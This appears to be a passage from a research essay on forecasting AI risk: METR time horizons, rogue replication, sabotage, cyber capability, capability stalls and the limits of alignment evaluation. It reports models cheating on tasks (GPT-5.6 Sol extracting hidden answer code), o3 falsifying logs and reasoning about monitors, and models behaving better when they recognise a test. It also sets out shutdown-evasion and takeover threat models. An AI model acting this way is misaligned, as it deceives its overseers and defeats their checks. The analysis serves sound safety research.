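METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed that time-horizon estimates are unreliable when a model often cheats. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

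| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

One set of runs therefore puts Sol either well below Rein's working week or beyond a month and a half. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. For the same reasons, it placed Sol below the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

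There has since been a rough test of Rein's heuristic. By autumn 2026, models could complete tasks of about a working week on METR's newer suite. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI, which fits "quite a bit" fairly well. Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's trial gives good reason to distrust such self-reports, and a large gain on one person's tasks can mean only a small gain for the company. The comparison between a week-long horizon and faster progress is also rough, because the speedup came from unreleased models that may be well ahead of public ones. Still, it suggests that AI can noticeably speed up research well before it can do a month of every kind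 of work.

### Operating outside human control

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and can evade shutdown. Barnes explains that evaluators have to break this scenario down into activities, such as finding enough computing power for a large model while a government tries to prevent it. They then have to break those activities down into tasks they can safely run. Each step loses some realism, because a repeatable test can't include real criminals, real victims or an opponent who adapts.

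Mistakes are more serious on this route than in software work. A programmer loses a few minutes to a failed test, while an agent that alerts a fraud team may lose everything it has gained. Suppose an operation exposes the agent to detection 20 times, with a 95% chance of passing unnoticed each time. If the chances are independent, the agent gets through all 20 only 36% of the time, and it may not get a second attempt. METR therefore expected that an agent would need much greater reliability, at much more complex operations, than METR's software tasks measure. A model could double its horizon on those tasks several times without improving much at the skills this route requires.

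In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR judged that agents inside leading AI companies might be able to operate without permission on a small scale, but could not yet withstand a serious effort to stop them. It expected such resilience to become more plausible within months.

### Sabotaging the developer's work

An AI system could also do lasting damage without leaving the company that built it. Developers increasingly use agents to write the code that trains and tests new models, and a fault hidden in that code could weaken later safeguards. METR acknowledged in its November 2025 assessment that this kind of sabotage could contribute to a takeover without a tenfold research speed-up or rogue replication. But it left general sabotage out of the assessment because it found it hard to decide which kinds to include and thought a convincing answer might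 require much closer work with the developer.

Time horizons are of little use for judging this route, because one small change in the right place may damage a system that took a month to build. The model's access and the chance that somebody notices the change matter more. METR's assessment relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that the company did not depend on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and that people kept some oversight of anything critical to security.

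A one-month horizon could weaken protections of that kind even if the model's skill at deception stayed the same. A manager who assigns an agent two hours of work can read the result. If the agent produces a month's worth of code overnight, the manager will probably read a summary and look at the test results. As agents get better at long projects, companies have more reason to trust them with large amounts of unread work, which makes sabotage easier.

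### Cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest for the cyber route. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In 2026 it reported complete attacks in 3 of 10 runs, and later in 6 of 10. The rise could be luck, since with ten runs each the exact 95% confidence intervals are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%. It is more significant that models completed the attack at all. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would imply a success rate of about 96% on each step, and 60% would imply about 98%.

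Those results are evidence against the suspicion that models can manage only short, separate pieces of work, because a 32-step attack requires doing things in order and using what was learned early on. But each step also gives fairly clear feedback, since the agent either gains access or fails to. Models may therefore still be good at long tasks mainly when they get frequent feedback. The results also don't show how models would fare against defenders who notice an intrusion and respond.

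OpenAI drew a stronger conclusion about its own model in September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra as its first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, the top level of its framework. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. By OpenAI's own standard, models became dangerous in this field when they could do only about a week of work on METR's suite, so the one-month mark comes too late to serve as a warning for cyberattacks.

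### How much further there is to go

Even if a model that can do a month of software work can't yet do catastrophic harm, it might be only a small improvement away from being able to. Barnes thinks about this in terms of a buffer, the gap between AI systems becoming extremely useful and becoming dangerous despite people's precautions. The buffer interests her because useful models could do much of the research on controlling their successors, if they become useful early enough.

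She illustrates the buffer with an invented ten-point scale of capability. Large amounts of alignment research require level 5, and elaborate schemes against the developer require level 6. At first sight the buffer is only one point. But a developer can also make scheming harder, for instance by monitoring its models and limiting their opportunities for certain kinds of reasoning. Barnes supposes that a model under the tightest constraints performs two points below its best. A model must then be capable of level 8 at its best before it can carry out a level-6 scheme under constraints. Since it was already very useful at level 5, the buffer is three points. In general,

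buffer = (level needed for scheming − level needed for useful work) + effect of constraints

Two of the three points in her buffer come from constraints on the model, so they exist only where people apply those constraints. If a thief copies the model and runs it without them, the buffer shrinks to one point. The assumption that scheming requires a higher level than useful research is also a guess. If scheming required level 4 and useful research level 5, even good constraints would leave a buffer of only one point.

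Barnes proposed the numbers only to explain the idea, and nobody knows where a model that can do a month of software work would fall on her scale. She told Filan that evaluators first needed a good measure of capability, on which a step near the bottom means the same as a step near the top. METR's time horizon was a later attempt at such a measure. It ranks models, but no experiment has shown what time horizon corresponds to being able to scheme under constraints.

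If each of Barnes's points were worth one doubling of the time horizon, a three-point buffer would last a year at four months per doubling. If each point were worth a tenfold increase, the buffer would last more than three years at the same rate. AI help with research could shorten either period, and if it doubled the pace, the year would become six months. Whether the premise that little further progress is needed is true may therefore depend on which of these values is correct.

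A buffer can also disappear without any new model, if people find better ways to use or fine-tune an existing one. Barnes distinguishes these gains from those that come from training a larger model, and she had expected more surprises from them after GPT-4's release. METR had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things that METR's own testers had thought impossible, and the actual pace was at the low end of the forecast. GPT-4 did improve a good deal, but gradually, through further training at OpenAI. This is mildly reassuring about sudden jumps, although the evidence comes from a single, much weaker model.

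Because nobody can measure the buffer well, Barnes suggests a cautious way to set warning thresholds. Evaluators can design the hardest test they can that a model would certainly pass before it became dangerous, instead of finding the danger point and subtracting a margin. They can raise the threshold as they learn more. One of her examples is whether a model can improve the efficiency of AI software as much as a top engineer could in a day. This is far less than a month of work, but it is still hard to test. A research engineer from Anthropic who tried a similar task scored nothing because they spent all their time on an ambitious idea that failed.

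Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models the company had as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Cotra went further after reading her METR colleagues' later investigation, writing that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). An early-warning threshold is meant to come before the danger, so models can cross it while the risk is still low. But METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic's models had crossed it, even after seeing extensive private data, and a late warning leaves less time to act before the danger arrives.

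### The version that survives

The argument that a model able to do a month of software work would be close to dangerous fails as a general claim, because a month of checkable software work doesn't require the planning and judgement that a month of one person's work usually does. The argument is more convincing for specific kinds of work and routes to harm. The ability to do checkable work is enough for cyberattacks, and by OpenAI's own classification, models reached a dangerous level before they could do a month of general software work. That ability is also enough to speed up AI research considerably, which brings other dangers closer, but a tenfold gain would also require models that can choose what to work on.

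If the month of work requires judgement, the original argument holds almost in full for escape from human control. A model that could run such a project alone, with vague instructions and no tests to correct it, would have most of the skills that METR's staff found weak in 2026, though not necessarily stealth. It would be reasonable to treat that model as close to dangerous until someone had shown otherwise. The risk of sabotage depends more on how much work a company accepts from its agents without reading it. No single time horizon covers all of these cases, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* calls for separate evidence on a developer's alignment incidents, on whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and on how much AI is accelerating its research.

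## Does capability progress stall near human level?

In a capability stall, developers' usual methods would stop producing large gains once models are about as good as skilled people. Models might then never gain the most dangerous abilities, even if they were close to having them. By late 2026, broad measures of capability showed no sign of a stall, and models had already gone well past most professionals in parts of mathematics and programming. There are still good reasons to expect limits, but they apply much more to work that is slow, expensive or hard to judge than to work a computer can check.

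### The trend so far

Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, 16 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's own recent figures.

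Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checked four measures of AI capability for a change of pace since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. The data were best fitted by two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models made a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Epoch dates the faster trend to early 2024, when people were saying that progress from the main training method had stalled.

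Progress in mathematics was even faster. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but these changes cannot explain most of the rise. Models also learned to reproduce published research from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores on CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

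All of these tests have answers that somebody can check, so a stall in work without checkable answers could begin without showing up in any of them.

### Running out of human examples

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. A model that imitated this text perfectly could know more than any one person, but the text contains no examples of work better than the best people can do. If imitation were the only training method, progress would slow as models approached the quality of their best sources.

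Reinforcement learning avoids this limit where a computer can check the result. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Training can then make the model more likely to repeat what worked. Nobody has to write the solution or even know it. Go programs passed the best human players by learning from games against themselves. Naam expects the same in other fields where machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, and he sees it happening in formal mathematics. He cites OpenAI's announcement of an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

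This method also produced gains without much larger training runs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the best models' scores had risen from 5% to 25% within the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. They thought capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off.

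Sceptics accept most of this but deny that it will spread to other fields. *A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning will not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where answers are easy to check. Workarounds, such as having another model judge the answers, would give a one-off improvement. Models would become reliable tools in the settings they were trained in but fail badly outside them.

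*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that the problem might last because models can't get good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Learning more from each example wouldn't help, because in most cases the examples don't exist. Simulations wouldn't help either, because AI researchers couldn't tell success from failure at a task they didn't yet understand. A model would have to learn such work by doing it in the real world, slowly and at some expense.

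If that is right, progress continues at the speed of deployment. Software and AI research would then be the fields least likely to run short of data, because AI companies use their own models for both every day and can record what happens.

### Feedback that takes a month to arrive

Long tasks are a problem for training even when a computer can check the result, because agents finish fewer of them in the same time. A developer that runs 1,000 agents continuously for 30 days collects 4.32 million results if each task takes an agent ten minutes, but 10,000 if each is a large project that takes an agent three days.

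The model also learns less from each result. When a project of 10,000 actions fails, a single reward at the end doesn't show which action ruined it. The training algorithm has to compare many projects to tell good decisions from bad ones. And if the model succeeds at 1% of its projects, the month of training produces only 100 successes to learn from.

Developers can add rewards along the way, such as credit for each test passed, but every such reward is another proxy the model can satisfy while harming the project. Greenblatt thinks developers generally won't be able to train agents with as many resources as the agents use in real work. He doesn't consider this fatal, because skill from smaller tasks may carry over to larger ones fairly easily, and an agent in training can launch experiments that cost many times more than running the agent itself.

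The growth of time horizons suggests that some skill carries over to longer tasks. METR's figure rose at least eightfold in about a year, between o3 and Mythos Preview, and it would be surprising if developers had found a large new supply of training tasks at every length in that range. However, Christiano's point about splitting work applies here too, since models may have split the longer projects into parts and finished them with skills they learned on short tasks.

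Some feedback is slow for reasons unrelated to AI, and more computing power does not speed it up. A clinical trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, and a company learns whether customers will renew their contracts only when the contracts end.

### Judgement that nobody can check cheaply

Greenblatt's main reservation about recent progress is that models in many fields have poor taste and judgement, which he describes as the ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious. He thinks they are improving at this substantially more slowly than at getting things done in general. One explanation he offers is that judgement comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't transfer well to other fields. He estimates that pretraining is progressing at perhaps a third to a half of the overall pace.

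A difference of that size compounds quickly. A skill that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, while one that improves at half that rate grows eightfold, and one at a third of that rate grows fourfold. However, Greenblatt thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, which could shrink the difference.

Agents can make up for some poor choices with extra effort. When Greenblatt tried to automate AI safety projects, his system completed fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. It often compensated for poor judgement by being far more thorough than a person would be. This works well when experiments need little compute, but badly when each one needs a large training run.

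*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested judgement more directly by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since, but these agents failed at the part of research where Greenblatt's account would predict failure.

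OpenAI's records of its own research cover many more tasks. In September 2026 Naam used them to calculate that the company's models had an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was no better than the average. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. His November estimate was much the same, even after adjustment for flawed tasks. He concludes that the models' ability to do real research is growing far more slowly than benchmarks imply.

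But OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours had at least doubled between March and October. The two findings are compatible. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two rates for each month, gives these rough horizons:

| OpenAI research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

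Each curve has only two points, so these figures could be well off, but they suggest that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The models could do many more long tasks but kept failing at a minority of short ones. Some of those failures may come from poor judgement or missing background knowledge. Others may arise because staff give better models harder and vaguer tasks, or because some tasks have no solution. Naam's reading of a flat horizon is therefore right for work the models can do dependably, but not for what they can sometimes do.

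80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AI forecasting. There is very little evidence about this gap outside AI companies. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending-machine businesses and a real café and shop with AI managers.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the need for judgement will hold AI research back for long. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the mathematics that models are now so good at, because much of it is a persistent search for easy gains. He points out that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that three years later one had solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. The comparison is convincing for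 small experiments, which agents can run by the thousand, but weaker for decisions about the largest training runs, because a company can afford only a few and has to choose well.

### A slowdown in computing power

AI companies have increased their computing power enormously every year, but they can't keep up that rate forever. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, considers what would happen if growth slowed around 2028. He cites forecasts that physical limits such as electricity may be manageable until 2030, but suggests that money could run short first, because even the largest companies and states can't keep multiplying their budgets. Greenblatt expects growth to start slowing within about three years of spring 2026, and saw early signs of this in the supply of memory chips.

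Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the effect on time horizons. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is the effective amount of training. The second equation describes how experiments, which use compute E, improve algorithms. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas become harder to find more quickly.

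If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, which fits if F is a power law with some exponent γ. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Every term but the last is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

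Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. After allowing each model and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for all of them explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the models used their compute. However, the line flattened a little at the top, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. The researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

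In OpenAI's own spending projections, growth in compute slows from about 2028. When the formula is applied to these projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches that length seven years later than the simple trend implies. A slowdown delays distant milestones most, because more of the progress towards them has to happen at the slower rate.

These dates assume the older doubling time of seven months. At the faster pace of 2026, models may reach some milestones before the slowdown begins. The next table applies the same rule to more recent figures, with growth halving in January 2028. The first two rows start from Mythos Preview in May 2026, using METR's lower bound of 16 hours and Naam's figure of three hours for the 80% horizon. The third starts from the rough October figure for OpenAI's research tasks.

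| Kind of work and success rate | Doubling time | One month if the trend continues | One month if growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% | 4 months | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| METR's tasks, 80% | 4 months | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% | 5 months | May 2029 | September 2030 |

The slowdown causes little or no delay on METR's tasks but a 16-month delay on OpenAI's. There is no sensible estimate of when the 80% horizon on research tasks will reach a month. At its pace between March and October, that would take about 15 years even with no slowdown, but the pace is calculated from a difference of three or four minutes between two rough estimates.

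The formula may also overstate the importance of compute. It assumes that experiments, not researchers' time, limit progress, which rules out a software-only singularity, where progress reinforces itself without more chips. Recent evidence does not fit strict proportionality very well. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

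Progress could slow even while total compute keeps growing. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. A developer that devotes 1% of its compute to reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to 50%. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total compute. Results from METR's newest suite do not show this slowdown yet, with a reported doubling time of about 3.6 months.

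### Is human ability a ceiling?

None of these limits depends on human ability as such. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle in current methods that would hold AI systems at human level. Their reasons include AlphaFold's success with proteins and the scale and speed at which AI systems could use merely human skills. Training against tests also gives reason to doubt a stall at human level, because a pass-or-fail test gives the same reward for a working program whether its author is worse than an average programmer or better than any who has ever lived.

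This is a good argument that progress won't stop at exactly human level, but it does not rule out a slowdown. People produce the examples used in pretraining and judge the work that no test can score, so human ability still matters for some kinds of training. Shah and colleagues treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for, which requires much less evidence than forecasting them.

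### Whether each doubling gets easier

Some researchers expect progress on long tasks to speed up on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, meaning it could still fail at some tasks, but not because of their length. If a finite amount of progress leads to an infinite horizon, that progress must include infinitely many doublings, so the later ones must come faster and faster.

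A simple model of error recovery shows how this might work. Suppose an agent makes e serious errors per hour and notices and repairs a share r of them. If any unrepaired error ruins the task, its 50% horizon is

h = ln 2 / (e × (1 − r))

If a model makes one error every two hours and repairs 90% of its errors, its horizon is about 14 hours. Raising the repair rate by 5 points, to 95%, doubles the horizon to 28 hours. The next doubling needs only 2.5 more points, and the one after that 1.25. If the repair rate rises steadily, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Greenblatt believes models have already entered this phase on easily checked software projects, because tests keep revealing their mistakes.

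However, repair rates may not rise steadily. The last few errors could be the hardest to catch, and if halving the number that get through always takes the same effort, the horizon grows at an ordinary exponential rate. There may also be errors that the model cannot recognise. If these make up 2% of the total, the horizon in this example cannot exceed 69 hours, even if the model repairs all the others. Good tests leave few such errors in checkable work, but in work that needs judgement there may be nothing to show that a decision was wrong.

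The historical data are inconclusive. Fithian found that some doublings had been much easier than others, and the easy ones came early. Epoch AI's best fit was a pair of straight lines rather than a steadily steepening curve. That pattern would suggest that a new training method caused the acceleration. But Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves fitted individual measures well.

### AI doing AI research

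AI systems could also speed up progress by improving the methods used to build them. The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is the best evidence that this has begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI raised the pace of progress by roughly 70%. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

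METR attached many caveats to these results. The index behind the figure of 1.9 measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. METR had little confidence in its finding about bottlenecks because its view of them changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic cut from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. On the other hand, METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to thezvi, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

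Naam accepts that Anthropic's models improved faster, but he attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the gain.

Even a large speed-up doesn't have to keep growing. In the equation for algorithms above, suppose AI labour replaces experimental compute as the main input, and the amount of useful AI labour rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next come faster, and progress keeps accelerating. If β is larger, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the added AI labour, so progress slows. A company could double its pace with AI help in either case.

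Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past data that if AI automated AI research, the resulting feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If each improvement led to another a fifth as large, the later improvements would add only 25% to the first gain (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on). In a 2026 economic model, METR's Tom Cunningham and colleagues also found that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion, Imas and Garicano think that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

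People also remain responsible for the most important parts of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few contributions on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who writes that METR found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He still thinks the pace could by default accelerate further.

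A lull might follow the current acceleration. AI may be helping companies find the easier improvements their current compute allows, so that an improvement due in two years arrives in one. A discovery that would otherwise take 15 years might still take almost as long. Progress would then look very fast until the easy improvements ran out. After that, its pace would again depend on compute.

The METR report nevertheless persuaded several forecasters to expect faster progress. In spring 2026 Christiano thought a conservative extrapolation gave two to four years until AI could strictly outperform people on projects done entirely by computer. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that by November Christiano was warning that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half. The disagreement is mostly about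 how soon models will acquire the judgement that research still needs from people, and METR's figures contain little direct evidence on that.

### Where a stall is most plausible

Progress would stall across the board near human level only if it also stalled on work whose results can be checked. Models have already passed most professionals on much of that work, with no sign of levelling off, and they can keep improving on it after human examples run out. A compute slowdown in 2028 would probably come too late to stop models from reaching a month-long time horizon on METR's tasks.

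A slowdown is much more likely in work such as choosing a research direction or running an organisation, where each attempt is expensive, results take months, and experts disagree about whether they are good. Models have improved even at this work, so a complete stop is unlikely. But they started further behind, so if compute growth slows in 2028, they will have more of the gap to human level left to close at the slower rate.

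AI research includes both kinds of work, so the length of any slowdown is hard to predict. Agents can already do much of the programming and run many small experiments, while people decide which results justify an expensive training run. If models can learn to make those decisions from records of past experiments, the slowdown could be short. If they can't, the few people with good research judgement will limit the pace, however fast agents become at everything else.

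## Can people still measure alignment in a model that outperforms them?

When developers hill-climb on alignment, they keep a change only if a judge, either a person or another model, scores the new behaviour as better. Test suites can check very little of alignment, so the judge has to look at what the model did and decide whether it was honest and stayed within its instructions. This gets harder when the model understands the work better than the judge does. By late 2026, new models' alignment scores were still improving, but developers had more reason to doubt what the scores meant.

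### What a weaker judge lets through

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 small changes to a model. Half make it one point better and half one point worse. The developer keeps the changes that the judge rates as improvements.

| How often the judge is right | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 50 | 400 points better |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 100 points better |
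| 50% | 250 | 250 | no change |
| 45% | 225 | 275 | 50 points worse |

In every row the judge has approved 500 changes, so the developer sees the same steady progress.

A judge does worse than chance when bad changes look better than good ones. Someone who knows less than the model will approve a plausible error, because spotting it takes knowledge they lack. Training then rewards whatever they approve, even if it is wrong. In a passage Wentworth quotes, Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for a candidate with helping Bob work out whether he should. Trial and error works well for persuasion because votes are easy to count, but it can't show whether Bob voted for what he really wants.

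Adding judges fixes only some of these errors. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 73% of the time. But if the same arguments fool all nine, the majority is right no more often than a single judge.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a limit of this kind by treating the judge as a channel that can carry only so much information about what people want. Suppose people might want any of M equally likely things, the judge can convey at most C bits about which one, and each answer is simply right or wrong. Then

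error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and a judge who conveys 4 bits, the error rate can't fall below 50%. A better judge who conveys 8 bits lowers that minimum to 10%, but with about a million possibilities the same 8 bits leave it at 55%. More labels don't lower the minimum if the judge's capacity stays the same. Once the model has learned all that the judge can convey, further training tends to fit the judge's quirks, which Cao links to sycophancy and reward hacking. The theorem assumes a simplified judge, and a real judge's capacity would be very hard to measure, but the result suggests that better judges matter more than extra ratings.

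### How iterative design fails

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) mentions two failures that he expects readers to know already. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that a design has to be right the first time, or a model might behave well to deceive its overseers. Most of the essay is about simpler failures that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

One risk is that training hides problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and over time they have more because nobody sees the new faults. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behaviour and training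 favours what they rate highly, works in the same way. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because people systematically overlook certain mistakes, so training selects for behaviour with those mistakes.

Another failure is not knowing what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and ordinary tests of a generator wouldn't check for that. Asking a second AI system for advice may not help. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a harmless ritual. If one adviser warns of an explosion and another says the ritual is for spying, the lord can't tell who is right even after hearing them argue, because he would need to know a lot of chemistry to follow the argument. He could try the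 procedure himself, but he would have to follow steps he doesn't understand from an adviser he has no reason to trust.

Some problems also take too long to appear for testing to catch them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people emerged only after decades of widespread use, and no laboratory trial of the fuel would have revealed it.

Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He agrees that organisations do this, and says the problems often become public only after a disaster. He thinks humanity has survived because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

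That answers the objection, but it also narrows his claim. If hidden problems usually surface in disasters that people survive, iteration still works in the end, despite the harm. It fails permanently only when a model is so capable that nobody can recover from the first visible failure. The argument was therefore weak for the chatbots of 2022 and gets stronger as models become more capable. It also leaves open how many faults training removes and how many it hides.

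### Correcting faults or concealing them

An invented example shows why that matters. A model has 100 faults, and its developer trains it until no visible fault remains. Training corrects 80% of the visible faults and conceals the other 20%, which still exist but no longer show up in tests. The number of real faults left is

faults left = 100 − 0.8 × faults visible at the start

Suppose a model has 100 faults, and training corrects 80% of the visible ones and conceals the rest. If 90 are visible at first, training corrects 72 and conceals 18, so 28 remain, including the 10 that nobody saw. If only 30 are visible, training corrects 24 and conceals 6, so 76 remain, including the 70 that nobody saw. The measured score is perfect in both cases because none of the remaining faults are visible.

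In the second case, concealment accounts for only 6 of the remaining 76 faults, so even a training method that concealed nothing would leave 70. Better training would help a developer who can detect most faults, but one who can detect only a few needs better ways to find them.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports a case in which the company couldn't tell whether training had corrected a model or the model was concealing its reasoning. In a test called Log Falsification, a model has to record readings above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Near the end of o3's capability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and in 54.9% of runs its written reasoning discussed how someone might grade or monitor it. By release, misbehaviour had fallen to 0.7% and discussion of oversight to 2.7%. o3 may have learned to behave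 well for good reasons, or it may have kept taking oversight into account without writing that down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the two apart.

The usual way of fixing faults may make this worse. OpenAI points out that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then work to improve their models' results on those tests. Each round removes only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so many rounds could favour models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is watching.

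### Models that recognise a test

Even a judge who can evaluate behavior accurately can still be misled if the model behaves differently when tested. During part of o3's capability training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not just learned to say this everywhere. Remarks about grading and oversight also became more common more broadly. Longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase, since it also occurred in Log Falsification, where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

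There is evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work by Apollo Research and others, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when they deleted remarks about being tested, and fell when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Neither effect was total, so awareness of being tested explains only part of the good behaviour.

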